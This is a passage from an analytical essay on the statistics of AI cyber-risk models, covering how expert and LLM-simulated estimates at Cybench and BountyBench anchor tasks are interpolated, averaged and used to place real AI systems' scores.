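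The middle anchors favour minutes, since the logistic curve in minutes passes closest to them, but a good fit between 7 and 330 minutes is weak evidence about what happens at 1,494 minutes. The curve implies that a system able to solve a 12-hour task would take a criminal group to a probability of about 87%. The experts' written reasons offer little support for so steep a rise. They mention solve times only in passing, and mostly concern what skills a task shows and how closely it resembles a real attack.

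The logarithmic scale is better justified, because going from a ten-minute puzzle to a one-hour puzzle is plausibly a bigger step in skill than going from a 20-hour puzzle to one that takes 50 minutes longer. But a logarithmic scale has no zero, so the 25% baseline can't be placed on it. In minutes or ranks, the baseline can go at zero as an extra anchor, which helps in estimating values for the six tasks easier than It Has Begun.

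The ranking is easy to relate to a published percentage score. If a system solved the tasks in order, solving 17 of the 42 would be a score of 40%, and solving 31 would be 74%. In the workshop's averages, the criminals' chance of success doesn't improve over the 14 places between Network Tools and Unbreakable. It then rises by 22.8 points over the next six places, including 10 points in the single step between Just Another Pickle Jail and Frog WAF. A logistic curve can't follow both the flat stretch and the sharp rise. The one fitted to all five averages gives only 54% for the hardest task in the benchmark, lower than the experts' average for Frog WAF.

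Ranks also depend on which tasks the benchmark includes. Adding ten easy puzzles would move every anchor ten places to the right and change every estimate in between, even if no AI system or expert's opinion changed. SaferAI's method now prescribes sampling at regular intervals along the ranking, but five anchors still leave wide gaps. The Cybench tasks that Murray and colleagues gave a later panel of experts sat at places 3, 11, 24, 34 and 38, which leaves a gap of 13 places, almost as wide as the 14 here. Even perfectly regular spacing wouldn't make equal steps along the ranking equal in danger.

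Extrapolation from Group B's answers depends heavily on the choice of axis. A logistic curve through the group's first and last averages, 25.5% and 38%, reaches 50% at a first-solve time of about ten hours if the axis is linear in minutes, but at about 140 hours, or nearly six days, if it is logarithmic. To learn at what level of capability these sceptics would become worried, one would have to ask them.

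### The Bayesian fit and imaginary trials

Murray and colleagues drew the curve in their own figure with what they call a Bayesian interpolation, computed by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). The analyst chooses a formula for the curve and a prior, which is a probability distribution over the formula's unknown numbers before seeing the data. The data then make some values of those numbers more plausible than others. MCMC draws thousands of sets of values in proportion to their plausibility. Each set gives one curve, and the spread of the curves at any first-solve time gives the uncertainty band. The method works with practically any formula, and Murray and colleagues don't state which one they used, so readers can't tell whether the curve has a floor or a ceiling. They present it as an illustration of the general trend rather than a source of precise probabilities.

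Murray and colleagues chose this method because it guards against reading too much into a handful of points and gives less weight to anchors where the experts disagreed. But that weighting could let the easiest task dominate the curve. The standard deviation of the five answers is 1.4 points for It Has Begun and 18.6 for Frog WAF, so under the common rule that weight is inversely proportional to variance, the easiest task would count about 180 times as much as the hardest. The experts probably agreed about It Has Begun because it lay so close to the 25% they had just been given, so the curve would fit most tightly where the answers add the least information. The paper's range for a system that saturates Cybench is 40% to 65%, and its midpoint is nearly six points below the experts' average for Frog WAF. Giving little weight to the hardest tasks could explain that gap, though Murray and colleagues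 may simply have rounded.

Statisticians have an older method for turning answers at a few chosen points into a curve, and every step of it is explicit. Bedrick, Christensen and Johnson proposed it in 1996 for logistic regression, where experts find it hard to say anything sensible about the coefficients a and b but can often say how likely an outcome is in a particular case. Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Synthetic Priors*, set out how it works. The analyst picks as many points as the curve has unknown coefficients, so two for a plain logistic curve. At each point the expert gives a probability and says how many observations that opinion is worth. Somebody who thinks that 10% of patients recover on a placebo, and is as sure as if they had seen ten patients, has in effect reported one recovery and nine failures. Beliefs of this kind at points x₁, x₂ and so on imply a prior for the coefficients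 proportional to the product, over the points, of

p(x)^successes × (1 − p(x))^failures,

where p(x) is the height of the logistic curve at that point. This is exactly the formula for how well a curve explains real trials with those results. The expert's opinion therefore enters the calculation as a small imaginary experiment, and real data, when they arrive, are simply added to it. One can also use more points than coefficients, in which case the curve no longer passes through every answer and settles on a compromise.

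The workshop's answers can be translated into this form by treating the five experts' estimates for each task as draws from a beta distribution (the standard distribution for a quantity between 0 and 1). A mean m and variance v then correspond to m(1 − m)/v − 1 imaginary trials. That gives about 1,050 trials for It Has Begun, 29 for Network Tools, 49 for Unbreakable, 12 for Just Another Pickle Jail and 6 for Frog WAF. Nobody in the workshop had evidence equivalent to 1,050 attacks. The number reflects how closely the five experts agreed, not how much they knew. To use this method, an elicitor would have to ask each expert how sure they were, which the pilot did not do.

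Polson and Sokolov also show how a logistic curve can go wrong even when the answers at the anchors are right. They simulated a trial of a skin drug with 300 patients on five doses, from none to 4 mg. Their prior used two anchors, a 10% response rate on placebo and 30% at the top dose, each given the weight of ten patients. The true rates were 10% and about 31%, so the anchors were almost exactly right. But the true response rose steeply at low doses and then levelled off, and no plain logistic curve has that shape. With or without the prior, the fitted curve put the placebo rate at between 15% and 16% and underestimated the middle doses. The prior made the uncertainty intervals 3% to 6% narrower, even though some of the estimates were wrong.

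With no patient data, as in modelling AI misuse, the errors would instead have been in the values between the anchors. A logistic curve through the correct end values of 10% and 30% gives 12% at 0.5 mg and 16% at 1.5 mg, where the true rates were 20% and 27%. A middle anchor would have exposed the problem, which is a good reason to ask about more points than the curve strictly needs.

The other example in *Synthetic Priors* is about extrapolation. Before the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, engineers had records of damage to the rubber seals on its booster rockets at various launch temperatures, but none for a launch as cold as 31°F. A logistic curve fitted to the records alone gives an extreme prediction at that temperature. Adding expert beliefs at chosen temperatures makes the prediction more moderate. Polson and Sokolov point out that expert opinion, unlike most other ways of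 stabilizing a fit, can add information from outside the range of the data. The workshop could have done the same by asking a sixth question about the 24-hour task. Without it, estimates beyond five and a half hours rely on the curve's assumptions.

An elicitor can also name a probability and ask experts what level of capability would produce it. Drug trials often target the dose at which half the patients respond. Polson and Sokolov note that an analyst can place an imaginary observation at the dose where the expert expects a 50% response, without handling the awkward ratio of coefficients that defines that dose. In the AI case, the elicitor would ask how hard a task a system would have to solve before criminals had an even chance. Group B might have said ten hours, six days or never, and any of these would have been more informative than extending its curve.

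This literature also covers models other than logistic regression. Garthwaite and Dickey wrote about quantifying expert opinion for linear regression in 1988, and Garthwaite and O'Hagan ran an experiment on eliciting opinion in the UK water industry in 2000. *Prior Elicitation for Generalised Linear Models and Extensions* (2023) covers a wider family of curves and cites both. The AI studies have so far taken little from this tradition. In the method paper, Murray and colleagues say that a modeller can later construct an explicit function by interpolating and extrapolating from the elicited levels, but they don't specify a method.

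### Averaging the experts before or after the fit

The curves so far pass through the averages of the experts' answers. One could instead fit a curve to each expert's answers and then average the curves. With straight lines between the points, both methods give the same result, because the estimate in a gap is a weighted average of the two neighbouring answers, and the weights depend only on the position in the gap.

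For most other methods, the result depends on whether you average the experts' estimates before or after fitting. Isotonic regression on the averages gives 35.7% for both Network Tools and Unbreakable. Applied to each expert separately, it changes only the estimates of experts 1 and 3, who had given Unbreakable a lower probability than Network Tools. Expert 1 gets 42.5% for both tasks and expert 3 gets 33.5%. Averaging all five experts afterwards gives 35.2% for Network Tools and 36.2% for Unbreakable, a small rise instead of a plateau.

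With logistic curves, the difference grows with distance from the anchors. If we draw a logistic curve through each expert's first and last answers, with time in minutes, and extend it to the hardest task, the curves for the three members of group A all exceed 99.9%, while those for both members of group B reach 83%. The average of the five curves is 93%, compared with 99% for the single curve through the group averages. With time on a logarithmic scale, the two procedures give much closer results, 68% and 70%, because neither group's curve is near the upper limit.

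The difference arises because an average of logistic curves is not itself a logistic curve. The single curve through the averages keeps climbing as though one moderately convinced person had given all the answers, while the two sceptics hold down the average of the five curves for as long as their own curves stay low. Averaging the five curves gives the experts' average belief about a system of a given capability, and the single curve gives something slightly different. However, each expert's curve rests on only that person's answers, so one careless estimate can distort it, particularly outside the range of benchmark scores the experts were asked about.

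A third procedure averages the coefficients. *Deriving Priors for Bayesian Prediction of Daily Response Propensity* (2019) describes a questionnaire in which 20 managers of survey fieldwork at the US Census Bureau and the University of Michigan estimated how often calls to different groups of people would get a response. The researchers translated each manager's estimates into the coefficients of a logistic regression, then used the mean and variance of each coefficient across the managers as the prior. In similar analyses, this competed well with priors built from historical data or published studies. Its advantage is that it produces a proper logistic curve and a measure of how much people differ. For the workshop, averaging the experts' coefficients gives 59.0% at Frog WAF instead of 58.2%, and almost the same extrapolations as the curve through the averages, so the majority's estimates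 also outweigh the sceptics' at the top end.

All three procedures produce a single curve, which for this workshop matches neither group's answers. Suppose a company wants to know the first-solve time at which an AI system would give this kind of criminal group an even chance of success. Straight lines through the overall averages reach 50% at 4 hours and 20 minutes. Group A's averages reach it at 3 hours and 12 minutes, and group B's never reach it within the workshop's range. A threshold set at 4 hours and 20 minutes would be too late if group A is right and unnecessary if group B is right.

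In the cyber report, Murray and colleagues avoid this by not averaging until the end. Their simulation picks one expert at random, takes all the risk factors from that person's answers, calculates the harm, and then repeats with another draw. The two camps therefore stay separate in the results, which have more than one peak. Keeping each expert's answers together also matters because somebody who is optimistic about one step of an attack may well be optimistic about the next.

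That can change the total as well as the spread. Suppose an attack had two steps, and the workshop's five experts gave each step the same estimates they gave for Frog WAF. Multiplying the averages gives 0.582 × 0.582, or a 33.9% chance of getting through both steps. Multiplying each expert's two estimates first and then averaging gives 36.6%, because experts with a high estimate for one step also have a high estimate for the other. The gap widens with more steps.

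## Nine cyber risk models built on five or ten tasks

Murray and colleagues first piloted the method on one step of one attack, and SaferAI then applied it to whole attacks. In the cyber report of December 2025, Murray and colleagues model nine kinds of cyberattack, from fraudulent emails sent by hobbyists to spying by state agencies on governments and defence companies. Each model represents benchmark results as a few discrete states, with a separate estimate of every risk factor for each state.

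Nine cybersecurity specialists made the estimates for one of these models, in which a fairly capable criminal group breaks into a small company through an application exposed to the internet, steals and encrypts its data, and demands a ransom. For the other eight models, SaferAI used experts simulated with one language model. The simulated experts also made estimates for the ransomware model, so their answers can be compared with the specialists' answers.

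### From 24 benchmarks to five tasks

Murray and colleagues looked at 24 cybersecurity benchmarks and kept two, Cybench and BountyBench. They rejected most of the others either because the tests are multiple-choice, which doesn't resemble a real attack, or because a language model marks the answers, so scores can change when someone replaces that model. BountyBench is a set of 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws in their software. An AI system has to find, exploit or repair the flaw in real code.

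Each factor is tied to only one of the two benchmarks. Factors that involve cryptography or an inventive use of tools are generally tied to Cybench, and those that involve exploiting weaknesses in working systems are tied to BountyBench. Neither benchmark tests social engineering (tricking people), so experts have to estimate how much AI improves a fraudulent email from its performance on hacking tasks. Murray and colleagues count this among the risk models' weaknesses. Tying a factor to both benchmarks might capture more of what a system can do, but with five anchors on each, experts would have to judge 25 combinations per factor instead of five.

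The modellers pick the anchors at fixed intervals in the difficulty ranking, then adjust them for variety. Murray and colleagues explain in the method paper that the modellers compare each pick with the tasks immediately before and after it, and swap it for a neighbour that would add a skill or type of attack the sample lacks. If the sample is still too uniform, they search further along the list. Suppose two of the five picks are about breaking weak encryption, and the task just after the second of these is about a flaw in a web server. Replacing the second pick with that task makes the spacing slightly uneven but gives the experts a better idea of what the imagined system can do.

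The Cybench anchors, at places 3, 11, 24, 34 and 38 of 42, are unevenly spaced. Five evenly spaced anchors with the same two ends would sit at about 3, 12, 21, 29 and 38, so the third and fourth are between three and five places harder than even spacing would make them. The model is coarsest in the middle of the scale, where a system could go from solving just over a quarter of the benchmark to solving more than half without reaching a new anchor. The last two anchors are only four places apart, and four tasks lie beyond the last one. The search for variety may well explain the uneven spacing.

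The same five tasks are also used for every factor linked to a benchmark. A task that helps an expert estimate the chance of breaking into a network may help very little with estimating the size of a ransom. Murray and colleagues suggest choosing a different subset of tasks for each factor in future. That would probably improve the experts' answers, but the model would need a state for every task that any factor uses. Most factors would have no estimate at most states, so the modeller would have to interpolate much more than now.

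For each anchor, the experts assume a system that succeeds in more than 90% of attempts, and the method paper encourages them to infer what else such a system could do. The network uses a looser standard, because its benchmark node records the hardest task a system completes in a single attempt. A system that solves a task half the time has an even chance of passing that test, but the experts' estimates for that state assume a much more reliable system.

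### A difficulty ranking without solve times

BountyBench has no equivalent of Cybench's first-solve time. It lists the size of each bounty, but Murray and colleagues found that this and similar measures don't always match how hard a task is. Instead, they had a language model rank the tasks in four ways. It gave each task a difficulty score, estimated how long a human would need, repeatedly picked the easiest task left, and repeatedly picked the hardest.

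They merged the four lists with a Borda count, a voting method that adds up each candidate's places. Here is how it would work for four imaginary tasks, where 1 is the easiest place on a list and 4 the hardest:

| Task | Difficulty score | Human time | Picking the easiest | Picking the hardest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
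| D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 15 |

The lists disagree about every task, but the totals give a clear order from A to D. Averaging reduces the effect of errors that occur in only one list, but not of errors common to all four, which seem likely when one kind of system produces every list. If the language model underrates tasks that need knowledge of obscure software, it will probably underrate them however one asks.

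A Borda count also keeps only the order of the tasks. If the model estimated that three tasks take a person 10, 20 and 30 minutes and a fourth takes 40 hours, the fourth would still rank just one place harder than the third. A curve through BountyBench anchors can therefore only use ranks on its horizontal axis, which have the same drawbacks as they did for the workshop's answers.

As a check, a cybersecurity specialist ranked a subset of the tasks, and Murray and colleagues compared the two rankings. The method paper suggests using Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings agree, for such comparisons, and reports a high correlation. With only two rankings, W equals (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, so two unrelated rankings score about 0.5 and a W of 0.8 means a correlation of only 0.6.

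### Fifty estimates per expert

The ransomware model has ten factors to estimate at five anchors each, so each expert makes 50 estimates per round. Each estimate consists of the IDEA protocol's four numbers and a written reason, so an expert who completes both rounds produces 400 numbers. Hemming and colleagues recommend 15 to 20 questions a day, and at that pace one round would take about three days.

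SaferAI's experts worked in their own time and met only for an online discussion between the rounds, which superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) moderated. The team approached 43 specialists to recruit nine. In the method paper, Murray and colleagues estimate that a single model takes up to a month of part-time work, and SaferAI says that one costs about $10,000 and takes about eight weeks. At that speed, nine models in a row would take well over a year. By then, some of the imagined anchors would probably describe systems already in use.

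To save effort, the team didn't ask about any probability whose baseline was already 85% or higher, on the grounds that AI can't improve such a step much. Even raising a step from 85% to 100% multiplies the attack's chance of success by only 1/0.85, or 1.18. But an attack can have several such steps, and the missed increases multiply. Skipping two steps at 85% could miss an increase of up to 38%, and skipping four could miss one of up to 92%. The real underestimate is probably much smaller, because no AI system makes a step certain and many of the skipped steps will have started well above 85%. Still, the cut-off can only lower the estimate of uplift.

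### How the nine experts answered

For the ransomware model, Murray and colleagues calculated the yearly damage for every combination of a Cybench anchor and a BountyBench anchor. The experts never saw these combinations. The totals come from multiplying factors that each depend on one benchmark or the other. The estimated damage rose steadily as the tasks on either benchmark got harder.

The totals rose steadily even though the estimates for some steps stayed flat and then jumped. Multiplying the factors smooths out these jumps because they don't all happen at the same anchor. A company that looked only at the total might expect danger to increase gradually, when the experts think one particular obstacle is holding attackers back.

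Not everyone's answers followed the pattern. One expert gave the same estimate for all five tasks on one factor, which could mean either that AI doesn't affect that factor or that the expert saw no connection between the factor and the tasks. Another gave a value a third of the baseline. Murray and colleagues suspect that this expert overlooked the baseline, and nobody seems to have noticed in the discussion.

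The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the tasks got harder, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. Murray and colleagues point out that this is partly because two people can't differ by more than 100 percentage points about a probability, but one can easily expect ten times as many attackers as the other.

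This matters most at the hardest anchors, where a single expert can largely determine the average. Suppose eight experts' answers imply yearly damage of $20 million and the ninth's imply $500 million. The mean is $73 million, more than three times the figure implied by the other eight. In the ransomware model, the experts' distribution for total damage was similarly lopsided, with a mean above the middle half of its values.

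Some experts gave narrow ranges even when their best guesses were far from the group's average. For each expert, Murray and colleagues correlated the width of the range with the distance between the best guess and the group's average. A high correlation means that the expert tended to give wider ranges when further from the group. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8 across the nine experts, with a mean of 0.38. We can't determine from these data whether the group or the confident outsiders were right.

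### Simulated experts at ten anchors

SaferAI could ask about ten tasks per benchmark instead of five because simulated experts don't tire. The team gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, five role descriptions, such as a specialist whom companies hire to test their systems by attacking them. Following the prompt, the model first breaks the benchmark task into steps and works out what a system able to solve it could do in general. It then proposes an estimate, checks it for over- and underconfidence, and settles on a final one. The team ran only one round because early trials showed no gain from a second. A human specialist then read through all the estimates to catch implausible ones.

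*LLM-Simulated Expert Judgement for Quantitative AI Risk Estimation*, a companion report by Quarks and colleagues (2025), describes tests of this procedure. According to Murray and colleagues' summary, the simulated experts could tell hard Cybench tasks from easy ones when asked to predict first-solve times from the descriptions. They estimated more uplift for harder tasks and responded sensibly when the testers changed the attacker's skill or the target's defences. They also agreed closely with one of the two groups from the pilot.

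In another test, the team took AI systems with known results on both benchmarks and asked for the uplift once from the Cybench result and once from the BountyBench result. Both questions concern the same system, so the answers should match, and they differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points. This is evidence that the states on the two scales are roughly compatible. But the test only covers levels that real systems had reached, which leaves out most of the BountyBench anchors, because the best system in the cyber report solved 12.5% of that benchmark in 2025.

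On the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the model multiplies its estimates, these gaps compound. If the simulated experts put the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per success each at half the human value, the total would be an eighth of the human total. In some of the cyber report's comparisons, the simulated and human totals differ by more than a factor of ten.

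The simulated totals were also jagged, while the human ones were smooth, because for some factors the estimates fell as the task got harder. One possible explanation, mentioned earlier, is that the language model judges difficulty better than the ranking does. Murray and colleagues also suggest that the model may respond to how closely a task resembles the attack step, so that an easy but relevant task affects its estimate more than a hard but irrelevant one.

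They also suggest that the smoothness of the human answers may be partly an artefact, because the experts received all five task descriptions at once, which may have nudged them towards estimates that rise from one task to the next. Someone who sees five tasks in order of difficulty can easily enter rising numbers before thinking hard about any of them. In the pilot, where tasks appeared one after another, two of the five experts lowered an estimate. A modeller who prefers the human curve because it is smoother may therefore be favouring an effect of the form's layout. The simplest test would be to give each expert a single anchor per factor and compare the averages across people, but with nine experts that would leave about two people per anchor.

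### Why the simulated experts gave lower quantities

Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study with other language models (Mario Fritz had also worked on the cyber report). Their two panels, one using GPT-5.1 and the other Claude Opus 4.1, also matched the human medians well on probabilities and differed from them on the numbers of attackers and attempts. But the errors didn't always go in the same direction as those of SaferAI's simulated experts. At the harder anchors, Opus 4.1's uplift estimates were higher than the humans', while GPT-5.1's estimates stayed closer to the humans' throughout.

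Both panels' estimates of the ransom size started below the baseline, so Lorenz and Fritz read the models' reasoning to find out why. According to the information sheet, 30% of victims pay, and those victims pay $550,000. In each panel, four of the five simulated experts multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, the average over all successful attacks, although the question was about the amount paid by victims who pay. When Lorenz and Fritz restated the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median at every anchor. Opus 4.1's estimates started close to the human median and rose to 1.7 times as high at the hardest anchor.

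An error of this kind affects every anchor, since each estimate builds on the same misread starting point, and no interpolation method would reveal it. Multiplying by 30% lowers an amount by 70%, which is also the largest gap that SaferAI found between its simulated and human experts. The match may be a coincidence, because SaferAI used a different language model and different prompts, but it is worth checking before concluding that simulated experts are inherently cautious.

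The choice of language model also affects the estimates more than the choice of roles. In the first round of Lorenz and Fritz's ransomware study, different roles on the same model gave estimates 2.4 percentage points apart per task, while the same role on different models gave estimates 4.8 points apart. After the roles saw a summary of one another's answers, the gap between roles shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. Asking one model to play five roles therefore gives something much closer to one opinion than to five. The estimates from SaferAI's simulated experts resembled those of the more conservative people in the pilot, and GPT-5.1's resembled those of the less conservative group, so how conservative a risk model's estimates are can depend on which company's language model produces them.

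Narrow ranges caused a different problem. In two of the nine models, espionage by top state agencies and ransomware against large companies, the estimated damage was lower with the AI of late 2025 than with no AI at all. Part of this came from the simulated experts' belief that existing tools slow skilled attackers down or mislead them. The rest came from how the team turns answers into distributions. For quantities it uses the PERT distribution, whose mean depends on the lowest value a, the most likely value m and the highest value b:

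mean = (a + 4m + b)/6.

Suppose the baseline damage per attack is most likely $1 million but could range from $0.1 million to $10 million. The mean is (0.1 + 4 + 10)/6, or $2.35 million. A simulated expert judges that AI raises the most likely value to $1.2 million, with a range of $0.5 million to $2 million. The mean falls to $1.22 million. The expert thinks attacks have become more damaging, but the model's estimate of expected damage nearly halves, only because the new range is narrower.

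Murray and colleagues gave the simulated experts the baseline's range, but the answers often didn't reproduce it. The people who estimated the ransomware model gave distributions with longer tails at higher capability, as one would expect when nobody has seen the system in question. The simulated experts were about equally certain at every level. This looks like a serious fault at the imagined anchors, because a decision-maker would see a narrow range where the least is known.

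### The steeper curve on BountyBench

In the ransomware model, the human experts' estimates rose more sharply from the easiest to the hardest BountyBench task than they did across the Cybench tasks. Murray and colleagues suggest that BountyBench tasks may give experts better evidence about real attacks because they use real software. Alternatively, the five BountyBench tasks may span a wider range of difficulty, so that each step between tasks is larger. The second explanation fits the scores at the time, when the best systems solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench.

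The existing answers can't separate these explanations, because the experts also used the two benchmarks to estimate different factors. BountyBench covers the steps that involve exploiting real systems, and AI may help more with those steps regardless of the benchmark. A cleaner comparison would ask the experts about the same factor twice, once with Cybench anchors and once with BountyBench anchors, using tasks on which real AI systems have similar success rates. Murray and colleagues propose something similar, and suggest that a benchmark may be unsuitable if its hardest tasks barely change the experts' estimates.

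Until then, readers can infer little from a curve's slope alone about how dangerous the next advance will be. Going from the fourth anchor to the fifth means solving four more tasks in the ranking on Cybench, but it could be a much bigger advance in ability on BountyBench, and the Borda count ranking doesn't show how much bigger.

### Ten narrow questions or one broad one

The results at saturation are higher than those for late 2025, but the team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions. Some critics doubt the models' structure as well as the numbers. In a 2026 online discussion, one argued that it would be more accurate to show specialists a real AI system, describe everything it can do, and ask them to estimate the yearly damage directly.

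This critic thought that multiplying separate factors leaves out the considerations that matter most. If attacks become more profitable, more people will attempt them. In the extortion example, if the number of criminal groups grew in the same proportion as their chance of success, the yearly damage would reach $61 million instead of $35 million. Defenders would react too, perhaps by using AI to find their own weaknesses first, and governments might step in once losses became visible. A specialist estimating a single step with everything else fixed cannot weigh these effects the way one answering a broad question can.

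SaferAI's researchers accept that the static structure is a drawback. They answer that specialists who face a broad question may each imagine a different scenario, so the organisers can't tell whether they disagree about AI or about what they were asked. The misread ransom question suggests that this happens with narrow questions as well. The critic's other point seems to me harder to answer. If experts agree on every narrow question and still disagree about the total, they disagree about how the factors combine, and the organisers have settled that themselves.

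The better argument for narrow questions is that they show where an increase in damage comes from. The cyber report divides the uplift among the factors in proportion to the logarithm of each factor's growth. If AI raises the extortionists' chance of success from 20% to 35% and their attempts from four to six a year, the shares are

ln(1.75)/(ln(1.75) + ln(1.5)) = 58% and ln(1.5)/(ln(1.75) + ln(1.5)) = 42%.

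A defender can use this breakdown, which a single number for total damage doesn't provide. Across the nine models, the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest source of uplift. But this finding may partly reflect who was answering. The breakdowns come mostly from simulated experts, whose estimates of quantities were lower than people's in the one model where both answered.

The choice also determines how many anchors a fixed number of questions can cover. The ransomware model uses 50 questions to cover ten factors at five capability levels. The same 50 questions could instead cover total damage at 25 levels on each benchmark, or at ten levels with five different descriptions of the company under attack. Nobody has compared the two designs on this problem. SaferAI says it would like to run both and use the broad estimates to find where the detailed model goes wrong, but has lacked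 the time and the money to pay the experts.

Data on real attacks may provide a check sooner. In the method paper, Murray and colleagues write that one of their ransomware models predicts a large rise in double-extortion attacks per criminal group once AI systems saturate BountyBench. In these attacks, criminals both encrypt a company's data and threaten to publish it. They expect the rise to be big enough for firms that track cybercrime to notice. If no rise appeared, that would count against the estimates at the hardest anchors. A rise would be harder to interpret, because AI ability and criminal habits change together and because the criminals might be using a freely available model well behind the best.

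## Placing a real system's score on the anchors

To compare a risk model with real attacks, someone must first decide which of the model's states a real AI system belongs to. In the method paper, Murray and colleagues say they want a model that immediately gives the risk for an AI system of any capability. But the cyber models have only five or ten states per benchmark, and few real systems match one exactly. An appendix to the cyber report explains how the team placed the best systems of late 2025.

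### Twenty tasks out of 42

For Cybench, the team placed Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same language model that played the simulated experts. Anthropic's system card (the developer's description of a model's abilities and risks) lists a score of 55% on 37 tasks, or about 20 solved. Technical problems had kept Anthropic from running the other five tasks. Murray and colleagues assumed that the model would have failed all five, which lowers the score to 20 of 42, or 48%. They also assumed that the 20 solved tasks were the 20 easiest. The hardest of these is RPGO, which took the fastest human team 45 minutes.

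RPGO is not an anchor, so they rounded down to the closest anchor below it. The simulated experts had answered for ten anchors, and the closest one below RPGO is Labyrinth Linguist, at place 19, with a first-solve time of 43 minutes. The human specialists had answered for only five, and the closest one below RPGO is Primary Knowledge, at place 11, with a first-solve time of 11 minutes. The same system therefore counts as able to solve 43-minute tasks in the version of the model that uses the simulated experts' answers, but only 11-minute tasks in the version that uses the human specialists' answers.

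Rounding down divides the 43 possible results into six groups in the human-based model:

| Tasks solved | Score | State |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | up to 5% | Baseline |
| 3–10 | 7–24% | Urgent |
| 11–23 | 26–55% | Primary Knowledge |
| 24–33 | 57–79% | Partial Tenacity |
| 34–37 | 81–88% | Shuffled AES |
| 38–42 | 90–100% | Randsubware |

Rounding down gives every system that solves 11 to 23 tasks the same damage estimate, although the best solves about twice as many as the worst. Solving a 24th task moves a system to the next state. If the experts' values rise in a straight line along the ranking, rounding down omits an average of 46% of the increase from one anchor to the next across these 13 scores. It omits 69% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is nine places past one anchor and four short of the next.

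The lower groups are coarse too. GPT-4o, with its five tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a score of about 20%, both round to Urgent. Murray and colleagues use GPT-4o's low score to argue that AI was too weak to distort the baseline figures, but their rounding puts GPT-4o one state above the baseline.

When a system scores near a boundary, the modeller's choice of published score can change which state it falls in. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55% of all 42 tasks, that would be 23 tasks, one short of the next anchor. Elsewhere the cyber report gives 60% for Claude 4.5. That would be 25 tasks, which is in the Partial Tenacity state. The benchmark's online leaderboard was out of date and still listed OpenAI's o3-mini as the best system, with 22.5%, or about nine tasks. A modeller who took that as the best current score would have chosen the Urgent state.

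Murray and colleagues call it conservative to assume that the model would have failed the five untested tasks. That assumption avoids overstating its ability, but someone assessing danger would more cautiously assume that the model might have solved them.

The different anchors also affect the comparison between human and simulated experts. For late 2025, the human estimates for the Cybench factors assume an attacker with an 11-minute system, while the simulated estimates assume one with a 43-minute system. The human experts still expected much more damage, and the gap would probably have been larger if both sets of estimates had assumed the 43-minute system.

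### A system that solves half of the medium tasks

Anthropic's system card also groups the tasks by first-solve time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 99% of the easy tasks (under 21 minutes), 50% of the medium ones (21 to 90 minutes) and 14% of the hard ones (over 90 minutes). Murray and colleagues used these figures to check their placement in two ways.

They first counted only the easy group, to include only tasks that the model solves consistently. The hardest anchor under 21 minutes is Primary Knowledge in both versions of the model. Then they added about half of the medium group (seven of 15 tasks), which led back to RPGO and so to the same anchors as the overall score. They describe the results as almost perfectly consistent.

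In the human-based model, all three calculations lead to Primary Knowledge. But the next anchor is 13 places further on, so quite different estimates of the system's ability would also have led to Primary Knowledge. With ten anchors, the calculation from the easy group alone leads to the 11-minute task, and the other two lead to the 43-minute task.

The experts' question assumes success in more than nine attempts in ten. Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieves that only on the easy tasks, so counting only the easy group fits the question best. It has roughly an even chance on medium tasks, yet the simulated experts' answers for Labyrinth Linguist assume a system that can complete everything up to that task. By this standard, the team chose too high a state for the models based on simulated experts.

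An attacker might still benefit from a system that solves half of the medium tasks and some of the hard ones, especially if failed attempts have no consequences. In the network, a state is the hardest task that a system completes in a single attempt, so those successes would count in full. The task numbering suggests that there are 14 hard tasks. At 14%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would solve about two of them, and its hardest solved task would probably be one that took the fastest team more than an hour and a half. Read literally, the definition would place the model well above either anchor the team used.

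Murray and colleagues acknowledge that different AI systems may pass the tasks in different orders, rather than strictly in order of difficulty, so placing a system's score on the anchors is an approximation. Part of the mismatch may come from how the tasks are ranked. The method paper defines difficulty as the success rate across a representative sample of AI systems, but Cybench's first-solve times measure human performance, and the BountyBench ranking comes from a language model's judgement. If the tasks were ranked by how many systems solve them, existing systems would probably follow the order more closely, but a later system with different strengths could still solve them in another order.

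### Adding up the ranks

BountyBench scores each task in three modes: detecting a flaw, exploiting it and patching it. Murray and colleagues use the detection results because they consider that mode the hardest and the most relevant to attacks. The choice of mode makes a big difference to the score. Stanford CRFM's *BountyBench* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, reports that OpenAI's programming agent Codex CLI scored 90% at patching and 32.5% at exploiting. The best detection score in the cyber report is 12.5%, achieved by Codex CLI running OpenAI's o3 model.

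That score amounts to five solved tasks. In SaferAI's ranking, which has 47 tasks, they sit at places 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. Treating them as the five easiest tasks, as the team did with Cybench scores, would ignore the fact that three of the five are hard. The team therefore adds up the ranks:

3 + 5 + 29 + 35 + 41 = 113.

It then looks for the longest run of tasks, starting from the easiest, whose ranks add up to no more than 113. The first 14 ranks add up to 105 and the first 15 to 120, so the system counts as able to solve everything up to task 14. In general, a system whose solved tasks have ranks adding up to S gets the largest whole number n for which

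n(n + 1)/2 ≤ S.

A system that solves the tasks in order gets exactly the right place. If it solves tasks 1 to 20, the ranks add up to 210 and the rule gives 20. For any other system, the result lies somewhere between the number of tasks solved and the rank of the hardest one. The rule is therefore a compromise, and other rules would put Codex CLI in very different places:

| Rule | Place | State with ten anchors | State with five anchors |
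|---|---|---|---|
| Longest unbroken run from the easiest task | 0 | Baseline | Baseline |
| Number of tasks solved | 5 | agentscope (3) | agentscope (3) |
| Sum of the ranks | 14 | paddle (14) | librechat (13 or 16) |
| Hardest task solved | 41 | curl (40) | mlflow0 (31) |

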